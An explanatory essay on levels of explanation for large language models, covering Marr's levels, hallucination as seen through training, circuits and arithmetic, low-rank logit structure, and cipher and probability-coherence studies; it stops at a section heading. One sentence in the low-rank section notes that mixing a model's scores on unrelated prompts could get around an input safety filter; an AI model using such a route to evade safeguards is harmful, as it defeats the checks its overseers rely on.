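# Levels of Explanation for Large Language Models

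## What a level of explanation is

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and calculates, using billions of stored numbers, which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People use different vocabularies to explain what these programs do. An engineer may talk about matrices and processors, a statistician about the data that shaped the model, an interpretability researcher (someone who studies how trained networks work internally) about components inside it, and an ordinary user about what the chatbot knows and how it tends to behave. A level of explanation is one of these vocabularies used at a particular level of detail. Much of the long argument over whether language models think or "merely predict the next word" comes from people accepting different levels as the real explanation.

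### One wrong answer, explained four ways

In a test at the AI company Anthropic, a researcher asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model, to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. According to the technology site Sify, the model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Karpathy is not one of its authors. Why did the model give this answer?

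One possible answer is arithmetic. The program turned the question into numbers, multiplied them by other numbers, and calculated a probability for every possible next piece of text. The first piece of the ImageNet title got a high probability. This answer is true, and anyone with the model's files could check each step.

Another answer concerns training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students facing hard exam questions. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, so guessing always gives a higher average score than admitting ignorance. Developers who tune a model to do well on such tests should expect confident guesses.

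*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looks for the cause inside the model. In its account, a circuit (a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation) steers the model towards declining to answer, and recognition of a familiar name suppresses that circuit. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch the refusal off, although the model had little stored about his papers, so it gave a plausible title from his field. The refusal stayed on when the model was asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, and the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper of his.

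A user might say that the chatbot is overconfident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) supports this, describing models as systematically overestimating the chance that they are right. It partly blames human raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The trait can loosely be attributed to a character, the Assistant. Kauvar's short research note, *Circuit Vignette*, describes early training as teaching the model a wide variety of characters and later training as making the Assistant the default. But "overconfident" is a coarse description that may fit open questions and not exam-style ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false items, which means that their stated confidence roughly matches how often they are right.

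All four answers can be true together, but they lead to different remedies for the mistake. Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing benchmarks score uncertain answers. Someone who accepts the circuit account would try to make the refusal depend more on what the model has stored about a person and less on whether the name is familiar. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also cites a mathematical argument that no language model can avoid such errors on every possible input. If that is right, the sensible aim is to manage and disclose them.

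### How a language model works

Before a model can process text, software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with an identifying number. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "unhappiness", which becomes "un", "h" and "appiness", with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token.

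The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two main steps. The attention step moves information between positions. For each token, the model computes how relevant every earlier token is and adds in a mixture of their contents, weighted by relevance. The feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector separately. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may at first carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and may lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This run from input text to probabilities is called a forward pass. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so the model produced the ImageNet title one token at a time.

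A model's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Lindsey and colleagues' answer to the Karpathy question is mostly about which activations were high when his name appeared. The training answer is about how the weights got their values.

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch a procedure slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further by training the model on examples of instructions and good responses. They also collect human ratings of its outputs and train it to produce the kind that people prefer. Developers of "reasoning" models also train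 them to write out intermediate steps before answering.

### Marr's three levels

The idea of explaining one machine at several levels is older than language models. The computational neuroscientist David Marr gave the best-known version in his book *Vision* (1982), where he illustrated it with a supermarket cash register.

Marr's top level is the computational level, which covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds. The reason it adds, and does not multiply, lies outside the machine, in what shoppers think is fair:

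- Buying nothing should cost nothing (0 + a = a).
- The order of the goods on the counter should not change the bill (a + b = b + a).
- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each should not change it either ((a + b) + c = a + (b + c)).
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund should cost nothing overall (a + (−a) = 0).

Marr takes these four conditions to define addition. Other operations can also satisfy them, but the example still works as an illustration. The algorithmic level covers how the device writes numbers down and the procedure it uses to add them, such as adding Arabic numerals from the right and carrying. The implementation level covers the physical machinery. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as a cash register built from transistors.

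The "why" half of the top level is easy to overlook. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, illustrate it with a group of brain cells that controls eye movements. The cells mathematically integrate signals about the eye's velocity to produce signals about its position. Integration is the right computation because the change in the eye's position is the integral of its velocity, which nobody could learn from the cells alone. For a language model, the corresponding outside world is the text it has to predict and the people and tests that grade it.

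Marr thought the three levels were only loosely connected, and that some phenomena need explaining at just one or two of them. Physical mechanisms mostly explain the afterimage left by a light bulb, for example. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Some network in the brain presumably has two stable states, but a full explanation must also include the fact that the drawing has two good three-dimensional interpretations.

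"Level" also has another meaning, which is often confused with Marr's. In levels of composition, wholes sit above their parts, so a cash register is above its circuit board and the board is above its transistors. Bechtel and Shagrir stress that Marr's levels are not of this kind. The carrying procedure is not a component of the cash register, and all three of his levels describe the same whole machine. A language model has levels of composition too, running from the whole network down through layers to individual artificial neurons, the small units inside each layer. Marr's questions apply at every one of them. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a post on the Brains blog, makes this point about nervous systems, where one can ask of a part of any size what it computes, by what algorithm, and in what material. Someone who calls circuits "low-level" may therefore be making either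 of two separate claims, that circuits are small parts or that describing them answers a "how" question.

### Where researchers put the same work

Given this ambiguity, people who apply Marr's scheme to language models assign the levels differently. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, place the training objective at the computational level, behavioural experiments at the algorithmic level, and circuits at the implementation level, because they treat artificial neurons as the counterpart of brain cells. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, places circuits at the algorithmic level and reserves the implementation level for hardware, such as processors and memory, and the rounding errors it introduces. Keller and Eisenmann take a middle position, placing single neurons at the implementation level and circuits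 at the algorithmic level.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) distinguishes the physics, biology and psychology of deep learning. Physics, the paper's own programme, is a mathematical theory of how training unfolds. Biology studies internal mechanisms, and psychology covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals. A footnote roughly matches the three to Marr's levels, with physics at the implementation end.

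| | Circuits | Training | What sits at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ku and colleagues | implementation | objective: computational | artificial neurons and weights |
| Angelou | algorithmic | procedure: algorithmic | processors and memory |
| Keller and Eisenmann | algorithmic | objective: computational | single artificial neurons |
| Simon and colleagues | biology (roughly algorithmic) | dynamics: physics (roughly implementation) | the mathematics of learning |

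The training column is unusual because authors place training at the top when they mean the objective, in the middle when they mean the procedure, and at the bottom when they mean the dynamics.

Circuits are hard to place in Marr's levels because a language model is software. In a brain, the network and the physical material are the same thing, but a model's weights can run on different chips. The network is an algorithm relative to the chips and an implementation relative to whatever procedure it has learned, such as carrying digits, so circuits can reasonably be placed at either level. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between the two, and Angelou calls the scheme "a leaky abstraction", in which any choice of boundary needs an argument. It seems safer to name levels by their vocabulary (arithmetic, training, mechanisms, traits) than to argue over Marr's labels.

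A level of explanation depends on how detailed the description is, as well as on its vocabulary. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracted circuits for individual examples from five models in the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Circuits built from large components were similar across examples of the same task, but they also overlapped heavily between different tasks. Circuits built from single neurons were specific to a task but inconsistent across its examples. Both kinds of circuit describe the model in the vocabulary of mechanism, but according to the paper, the large-component circuits are too coarse to isolate what is particular to a task, and the neuron circuits are too fine to characterise the task in general.

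### Four positions

The boldest position is that one low level is enough. It is especially appealing for language models because their bottom level, unlike that of a brain, is completely known. In neuroscience, Bechtel and Shagrir attribute a version of this position to researchers who think an explanation needs only the details of neural implementation. Bechtel and Shagrir reply that the same pattern of organisation can produce the same result in very different materials. For example, if X and Y inhibit each other, the pair can act as a switch that needs a strong signal to turn on and stays on until the signal falls well below that strength. Biologists found this arrangement in gene regulation, and models of it work across a broad range of settings. A researcher who had only the details of each case would have to simulate every one from scratch.

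Keller and Eisenmann object to the related claim that a model trained to predict tokens can only stitch together likely tokens. They argue that a simple objective can produce complicated ways of meeting it, as the pressure to survive and reproduce has produced territorial defence and social bonds.

On another view, mechanisms are the privileged level because they sit between the arithmetic and the behaviour, and because researchers can manipulate them directly, which is hard to do with a personality. Marr would have disagreed, since he compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Simon and colleagues raise the separate concern that mechanisms may make sense only in light of the training that formed them, much as anatomy makes sense in light of evolution.

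Others argue that emergent properties need a level of their own. Marr gave the example of gas in a bottle, which physicists describe by its temperature and pressure rather than with an equation for each particle. They also try to show that the two descriptions agree in principle. The dispute is over whether a language model has any quantity like a gas's temperature, and whether such a quantity would be more than a convenient summary.

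The last position is that the right level depends on the question. Marr's examples of the afterimage and the Necker cube suggest this, Angelou ends with a pragmatist proposal, and Simon and colleagues expect that study at every level will prove necessary. This is the easiest position to agree with, partly because it is stated too loosely to be easily proved wrong. It needs a way to show when an explanation serves its intended purpose poorly.

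### Three tests

One test of an explanation is whether it predicts cases that nobody used to build it. In an example that Ku and colleagues describe, researchers reasoned from the training objective and predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that should make no difference. GPT-4, a model from 2023, then counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in writing. In the Karpathy case, the trait answer does worse on this test, because an "overconfident" model should also have invented a paper for Josh Batson, and the model declined to.

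An explanation must also correctly predict how behaviour changes when researchers intervene on the thing it names, whether in the input, the activations or the weights. Ku and colleagues explain that observation is not enough, because finding a pattern in the activations that tracks some fact shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. One way to test this is activation patching, in which the experimenter replaces the activations at one place in the network and observes the output. If the familiar-name account is right, switching on the recognition signal for an obscure researcher should make the model stop declining to answer and start inventing papers. Kalai and colleagues' proposal implies a much more expensive intervention, rewarding admissions of uncertainty, which should reduce confident guessing.

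The remaining test is compression, or how much detail an explanation lets people discard while its predictions stay accurate. Simon and colleagues note that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as large as the world, and of little use. The arithmetic of a forward pass is like that map. It perfectly predicts every new case and the result of every intervention, since anyone can rerun the program, but it discards nothing. "Overconfident" reduces billions of weights to one word, but its prediction for Batson is wrong. The familiar-name account takes a sentence or two and is right about both researchers, though two names are weak evidence that it would be right about a third.

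## What the arithmetic of the model explains

Everything a language model writes comes from simple operations on stored numbers, and some people think this settles what the model is. In the talk *What is an LLM?* (emptysqua.re, 2026), a computer scientist says that there is no magic and that models like GPT are "just doing arithmetic, on a very large scale". More often, people say that a language model is "just linear algebra", the mathematics of vectors and matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). The claim about arithmetic is true, but the one about linear algebra is only nearly true, because it leaves out the part of the computation that gives the model most of its flexibility.

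### One attention step, worked by hand

A calculation is linear if doubling the input doubles the output, and if adding two inputs gives the sum of their separate outputs. Multiplying a vector by a fixed matrix is linear. Multiplying by one matrix and then another is the same as multiplying once by their product, so a model built only from such steps would be equivalent to a single matrix, however many layers it had.

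The attention step, which moves information between tokens, has this formula:

Attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain a query, a key and a value for each token. The model computes these by multiplying the token's current vector by each of three weight matrices. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax then raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive shares that add up to 1.

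Take the phrase "baseball bat" and suppose that each token's vector has only two numbers, one for "animal" and one for "sport". Real vectors have thousands of entries, which rarely have such tidy meanings. Suppose also that the query is the sum of a token's two numbers, the key is its sport number, and the value is the vector itself. Keys are then one number long, so √d is 1. The query for "bat" is 1 + 1 = 2, and the rest of the calculation goes like this:

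| | "baseball" | "bat" |
|---|---|---|
| Vector (animal, sport) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Key | 2 | 1 |
| Score (query × key) | 4 | 2 |
| e to the power of the score | 54.6 | 7.4 |
| Share | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The output for "bat" is 0.88 × (0, 2) + 0.12 × (1, 1), or about (0.12, 1.88). The model adds a version of this to the vector for "bat", which now leans heavily towards sport.

If we double both input vectors, a linear step would double the output to (0.24, 3.76). But the query and the keys have both doubled, so the scores are 16 and 8, the softmax gives "baseball" a share of more than 99.9%, and the output is almost exactly (0, 4). This happens because the scores multiply one part of the input by another, and the softmax exaggerates the differences between the scores. Real models rescale their vectors before attention, which would undo a simple doubling, but the rescaling is not linear either.

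The feed-forward step has its own nonlinear part, the activation function. Qwen 3, a family of open-weight models, uses one called Swish, which multiplies a number x by a fraction between 0 and 1 that grows with x. In its simplest form, Swish turns 2 into 1.76 and −2 into −0.24. A linear function that turned 2 into 1.76 would turn −2 into −1.76.

### What a complete trace answers

In a model that uses all its weights for every token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token, plus attention operations, which increase with the length of the text. A person checking one operation per second without stopping would need more than 4,400 years to check a single token.

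A record of all these operations would answer some why-questions well. Suppose the same prompt gets different answers on two machines, even though the program always picks the most probable token. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. If two tokens were almost tied, the record would show the rounding difference that put a different one first on each machine. An explanation in terms of the model's training or personality would not help here.

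The trace is much less helpful with the paper that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly credited to Andrej Karpathy. It would show that the first token of the ImageNet title scored higher than any token that could have begun a refusal. It would also contain every multiplication that Karpathy's name affected, without marking the few that mattered. Finding out what happens with Josh Batson's name would require a second trace, which would differ from the first in billions of places. Someone would still have to work out which differences made the model decline to answer.

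### An exactly linear copy, for one input

Researchers can remove the nonlinear parts of a model without changing its output, but only for one input at a time. Golden did this in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion weights.

The method works because each nonlinear operation in these models has the form A(x) · x, where the multiplier A(x) depends on the input x. In the worked example, the shares 0.88 and 0.12 are the multipliers. If they are held at those values, the output is a fixed mixture of the two value vectors, which is linear. Swish works the same way, since 1.76 is 0.88 times 2. Golden runs the model on a text, freezes all such multipliers at the values they took, and then computes a Jacobian for each input token, a matrix that lists how much each output number changes with each input number. He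 calls these Jacobians "detached" because the software treats the frozen multipliers as constants when it computes the rates of change. Multiplying each token's initial vector by its matrix and adding up the results reproduces the model's final vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, which is close to the limit of the computer's precision. The ordinary Jacobian, computed without freezing the multipliers, gives a much larger error.

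This result does little to vindicate "just linear algebra", because exactness at a single point is easy to achieve. For example, x² can be written as x · x. Freezing the first x at 3 gives 3x, which is exactly right when x is 3, but when x is 4 it gives 12 instead of 16. Golden is explicit that the detached Jacobian is accurate only for the text used to compute it, and fails even for slightly different inputs. Each new text needs new matrices, so the method predicts no new cases. It also doesn't explain why "baseball" gets 88% of the share in "baseball bat", which is what one would most like to explain, because the frozen version starts with that number fixed.

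The matrices have some value as a description. Golden found that a few directions account for most of what each matrix does. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The main input directions correspond to tokens such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the main output directions correspond to "most" and "first", both reasonable continuations. Golden also used matrices from individual layers to push concepts into unrelated text, so they give some control over the model. But the matrices' explanatory value comes from the small number of important directions, which the exact equivalence did not guarantee.

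### Limits on a single pass

Mathematics can also explain a model's behaviour without following any particular calculation. A forward pass goes through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that this restricts what a transformer (the attention-based design that most language models use) can compute in one pass. They showed that if the model stores its numbers with limited precision, a simple kind of circuit, with a fixed number of layers of vote-counting gates, can compute anything that the transformer can.

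Suppose five cups stand in a row, and each instruction in a list rearranges them. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that no circuit of this kind can work out the final order for lists of every length. If they are right, any such transformer that has to answer in one pass will fail once the list is long enough, whatever its training data. If the model instead writes down the order of the cups after each instruction, every new token brings another forward pass, so computation grows with the length of the list. This is one reason why writing out intermediate steps helps.

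This explains a failure, including in models that nobody has built yet. But it applies only to lists that are "long enough", with no length specified, so a model that fails after ten instructions may be failing for some other reason. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) similarly complain in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* that theoretical frameworks of this sort often cannot make precise predictions about modern models.

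### Patterns in the output scores

Golowich and colleagues study a model's logits, the scores that the softmax converts into probabilities for the next token, without examining the model's internals. They arrange the logits in a table. Each row is a prompt, each column is a possible continuation followed by one candidate token, and each entry is the model's score for that token after the prompt and continuation. They built tables from up to 10,000 prompts and as many continuations, usually keeping only the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation.

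Golowich and colleagues found that such a table has approximately low rank, which means that mixtures of relatively few basic rows nearly reproduce all the others. This would be impossible if every prompt had its own unrelated effect on the scores. For OLMo-7b, an openly available model, the approximation error fell along a regular curve as they increased the number of basic rows from 5 to 500. The curve had a similar shape for tables with as few as a sixteenth of the entries.

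They then used this structure to generate text. They wrote the row for a target prompt as a mixture of the rows for unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense. They queried the model only on the unrelated prompts, mixed its scores in the same proportions, and used the result to choose each token. This produced coherent continuations of the target prompt. With OLMo-1b, a smaller model, the resulting probabilities were closer to the model's real ones than those of strong baselines, including earlier checkpoints of the same model. The method could be used to get around a safety filter that checks incoming prompts, since the filter might see only the harmless or meaningless ones.

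The pattern does well on prediction and compression. The relations between rows were consistent across language models and mostly held when the researchers replaced the continuations with random tokens. Golowich and colleagues also proved that a model with exactly low rank is equivalent to a simple machine. The machine's memory is a short vector, which it updates with a linear rule that depends on the latest token. Such a machine is about as close as a language model could come to being "just linear algebra", although it still needs a softmax to choose its next token.

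Real models have this structure only approximately. It is absent when training begins, appears early in pretraining, and continues to change. The equations of the forward pass cannot by themselves explain why the structure is there, because the same equations apply to an untrained model that lacks it.

### Is "just linear algebra" a deepity?

In The Algorithmic Bridge's *Anna Karenina, a Book Like Any Other*, Alberto Romero calls "AI is just linear algebra" a "deepity". The philosopher Daniel Dennett used this word for a statement that seems profound because it has two readings, one true but trivial and the other important but false or meaningless. The claim is trivially true if it means that a chatbot's operations are matrix multiplications, much as a novel is ink on paper. Romero says it is false if it means that nothing else about the chatbot is worth studying.

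He is right that people slide from one reading to the other, but his case against the important, deflationary reading is weaker. He argues that nobody knows what does or does not emerge when an enormous number of tiny elements interact. If so, nobody knows that the deflationary reading is false either. Showing that it is false takes a specific finding, and the low-rank pattern is a better candidate than the size of the network.

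Romero also quotes the biologist Michael Levin, who tells AI developers that "it's just linear algebra and you're just chemistry". In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, Levin says that the rules of biochemistry do not explain everything we want to know about psychology, and that it is a mistake to think the rules of an algorithm explain everything about a machine. Suppose someone explains a proof, and a physicist in the room accounts for it by describing how air particles moved from the speaker's mouth to the listener's ear. The account may be complete as physics, but anyone who wants to understand the proof should ask a mathematician.

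Levin's evidence from computing is an experiment with sorting algorithms, short programs that put numbers in order by comparing and swapping them. His group had each number follow its own algorithm, assigned at random from two. At the start, a number's neighbour had a 50% chance of following the same algorithm. This chance rose during the sorting and fell back to 50% by the end. Neither program contains any reference to which algorithm a neighbour follows. When Lex Fridman, the host, suggested that a theorist could probably prove why this happens, Levin agreed completely. But his point is that people had studied these programs for decades without predicting it. In an earlier interview, organism.earth's *Consciousness, Biology, Universal Mind, Emergence, Cancer Research*, he describes emergence as a measure of how much something surprises an observer who already knows the rules.

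The experiment supports the modest claim that knowing every step of a program is different from knowing what the steps produce together. Levin goes further and calls the clustering an "intrinsic motivation", something the numbers want to do. The data do not require this, because the order of the swaps is enough to explain the temporary clustering.

A reader called Mark replied in the comments on The Algorithmic Bridge that a trained model's outputs follow from its inputs through matrix operations, so anyone who thinks there is something more should be able to specify it in technical terms. Romero answered by asking him to specify how consciousness arises from brain activity. This is a poor answer, since an unsolved problem about brains does not excuse a vague claim about language models, and Mark had not mentioned consciousness.

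Mark's demand is fair, and it can be met. "The table of scores has approximately low rank" is a technical statement about a model, with a definition and a measured error, and it does not appear in a list of the model's operations. Mark gives another example in his own comment. He gave Mistral-Nemo 12B the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice* and gradually increased the randomness with which the program picked tokens. With no randomness, the model completed Austen's first sentence and went on to a dull summary of the romance. With more, it wrote variations on the plot, until at a certain setting it switched rapidly to gibberish in several languages. Mark thinks this shows how limited the model is, and perhaps it does. But he found the pattern by reading the text, and he described it in terms of plots and languages.

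Another commenter, Anatol Wegner, argued that a neural network already has an exact mathematical description, and that in any natural science nothing more would need explaining. Marr's bottle of gas is a counterexample, since physicists still need its temperature and pressure. Wegner also said that a network is a static function with no internal dynamics, so the idea of emergence does not apply to it. That may be reasonable for a single forward pass, but when a chatbot is in use, the program feeds each token back into the model, and the resulting system does change over time.

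### Could the full calculation be the shortest explanation?

A more serious argument for staying with the arithmetic draws on Stephen Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002), which argues that many computations are irreducible, meaning that no method finds the result much faster than carrying out every step. His best-known example, Rule 30, repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells using a rule that fits in a sentence. The resulting pattern looks random, and nobody has found a general shortcut for predicting a much later row. If language models were like this, the 140 billion operations might be the shortest possible account of why a token appeared.

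Wolfram himself drew nearly the opposite conclusion about chatbots. In a 2023 essay on ChatGPT, he argued that irreducible computations are hard for neural networks to learn, and that their success at writing essays suggests that essay writing is computationally shallower than people had assumed.

A calculation that took much less computation than running a language model, and kept predicting its outputs on new prompts, would count against the model's irreducibility. The low-rank tables are partial evidence, because a few hundred basic rows can approximate thousands. They are not decisive, since Golowich and colleagues still ran the model to get the scores they mixed. A shortcut also does not have to predict everything. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible systems of cells is predictable. Similarly, it may be easy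 to predict whether a chatbot will decline to answer, even if no shortcut can predict its exact wording.

Even an irreducible calculation can have a short explanation. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to apply Rule 30 for 50 rows, writing out each row, and it does so correctly. There may be no way to get the last row without working through the others. But "it is applying Rule 30" explains what the chatbot is doing, and anyone who knows this can compute the same rows with a tiny fraction of the operations that the language model used.

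## What the training objective explains

We can often predict how a system will behave from the problem that shaped it, without looking inside it. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds each year and dig them up months later. Scrub jays are related birds that depend much less on buried food. A biologist who knew only this could predict that nutcrackers remember places better, and in experiments they do.

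*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies this strategy to language models and calls it the teleological approach, after the Greek word for a goal. "Autoregression" means predicting each token from the tokens before it. The strategy has an advantage here over its use in biology, because developers write a model's training objective themselves, whereas biologists have to work out what evolution favoured.

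The approach is most informative when people use a system for a task other than the one that shaped it. The human spine is a modified version of one that evolved for walking on four legs, which helps explain why back pain is so common. Pretraining shapes a language model to predict internet text, but people then ask it to count, sort and break codes.

### Why probable answers have an advantage

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq" and "changed" becomes "punatrq". Every coded message has exactly one correct decoding, so it shouldn't matter how common the decoded words are.

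McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the journal version of the study, use Bayes' rule to explain why it makes a difference anyway:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The left side is the probability of an answer given the prompt. The first term on the right is the likelihood, which measures how well the answer fits the coded message. The second is the prior, the probability of the answer as a piece of text, regardless of the message. For a perfect decoder, the likelihood is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others, so the prior has no effect. But a network that has learned the cipher from examples will probably give some wrong answers a likelihood slightly above 0, and a wrong answer with a high enough prior can then be more probable than the correct one.

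Suppose the correct decoding is "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." Suppose also that "changed" is 200 times as probable as "chanted" in that sentence, and that the model is slightly unsure about one letter. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| | "chanted" (correct) | "changed" |
|---|---|---|
| Relative prior | 1 | 200 |
| Likelihood of "punagrq" | 0.98 | 0.01 |
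| Prior × likelihood | 0.98 | 2 |
| Share of the total | 33% | 67% |

The model answers "changed", although the letters favour "chanted" by 98 to 1. If the coded word had been "changed", a model with the same skill would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Reducing the stray likelihood from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the probability of "chanted" to 83%. A better decoder therefore makes fewer of these mistakes, but improbable answers are still harder to get right.

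GPT-4 made this mistake with this sentence, and it also changed "a bridge of their owl" to "a bridge of their own". When a model can barely decode a cipher, all answers fit the message about equally well, so its output depends almost entirely on the prior. For example, GPT-4 replied with "To be or not to be" when given a sentence about a doctor of humanities, encoded with a shift of 10.

### Results on models from 2023 and 2024

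McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks. The cipher tasks used ordinary news sentences, versions with unlikely words substituted ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and shuffled versions of those. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. When the task was to put reversed sentences back in order, it restored 97% of the ordinary ones and 53% of the shuffled ones.

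GPT-4 is much more accurate at counting 30 letters than 29, which fits the same pattern. Longer lists are generally harder, so McCoy and colleagues also compared common numbers with their neighbours on both sides, which kept the average length the same. The models still did better on the common numbers.

Shuffled sentences are an extreme case of improbable text. The difference in accuracy was much smaller in a task where the answer was always a single real word. GPT-4 got 76% right when the word was common and 67% when it was rare.

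By the same reasoning, a model should have trouble with rare tasks, because its likelihoods will be noisier when it has seen few examples. For instance, the shift ciphers most common in web text move letters by 1, 3 or 13 places. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A general method that worked for shifts of 1 and 3 would also work for 2, so GPT-4 was probably not following one.

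Sorting gives the clearest evidence. In a large sample of web text, "alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common as "reverse alphabetical order", and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but only 32% in reverse. Ascending and descending order appear about equally often in the sample, and GPT-4 sorted 82% of number lists correctly in ascending order and 80% in descending order. The approach correctly predicted a gap for words and almost none for numbers.

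Some results fit this explanation less well. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, although 13 is by far the most common, and Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts.

### Reasoning models and later tests

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that the extra training of OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, did not remove the bias towards probable text. The model's accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

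The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with "i". High accuracy could also hide a remaining difficulty. When o1 formed acronyms, it scored 100% using the first letters of words and 99.9% using the second letters, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the second version.

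The evidence since then is less direct. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with a shift of 12. At best, GPT-4o got 36% of natural texts and 20% of random ones exactly right. In another example, it had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. It decoded the first string as the English word "ranker" instead of "rakibo", but correctly decoded the second as the meaningless "zlmqwe".

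*CipherBank* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, made many errors on names in two of its ciphers. This is roughly what we would expect from the Bayesian argument, since names are hard to guess from context. In *Rashid* (2026), GPT-5.1 had to decipher texts in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French, and consistently guessed that the hidden language was English. That looks like the effect of a strong prior, but neither study compared probable and improbable answers in the same cipher, which McCoy's group had done. The old percentages also don't show how well a current chatbot decodes messages, especially if it can write and run code.

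### Do a model's probabilities add up?

Researchers can also compare a model with the rules that an ideal solution would obey, as Marr compared a cash register with the rules of addition. For example, a model that assigns event A a 70% probability should assign "not A" 30%. The softmax guarantees such consistency only for next-token probabilities. A chatbot gives a figure like "70%" as text, and it may give an inconsistent figure when asked separately about "not A".

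Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about weather and politics in 2025. One of their checks used this identity:

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The models' answers typically broke such rules in a pattern also found in people. The totals were too high when an identity added more terms than it subtracted, and near zero when it added and subtracted the same number of terms. One explanation is that each judgment moves part of the way towards 50%. Suppose a model turns every underlying probability p into 0.8p + 0.1. If rain has a probability of 0.6, "cold and not rainy" 0.2, and "rainy or cold" 0.8, the model will give 0.58, 0.26 and 0.74. The first two minus the third should equal 0, but the model's figures give 0.10. Checking only that "rainy" and "not rainy" add up to 1 can miss this systematic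 error, because the model will give them 0.58 and 0.42.

Current models mostly pass the simple check. Potash (2026) tested seven models in *Latent Coherence*, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and found that probabilities that should add up to 1 typically summed to within 0.02 of it. He also tested the law of total probability, under which an overall probability must equal the weighted average of the probabilities in each possible case.

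In one example, sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Given the evidence, there is a 25.8% chance that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful. If the newspaper is careful, the plant has an 11.4% chance of closing, and if it is careless, 37.4%. The overall chance of closure is therefore 0.258 × 11.4% + 0.742 × 37.4%, or 30.7%. Potash asked for each figure in a separate conversation, so that no model could adjust one answer to fit another.

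GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, equivalent to roughly 7 to 9 points for probabilities near 50%. These persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers tended to be higher than their own figures implied, while Gemini's tended to be lower.

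Zhu and Griffiths suggested that the next-token objective itself produces the human-like pattern. Potash tested a different rule on different models, so his results do not refute this, but they make a single shared cause less likely for the errors he found. He suggests that these errors come from each model's particular training. Whatever their cause, the inconsistencies can help a user spot doubtful answers without knowing the truth, because within every model, answers that were further out of line with the model's other figures tended to be less accurate.

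### How much the objective settles

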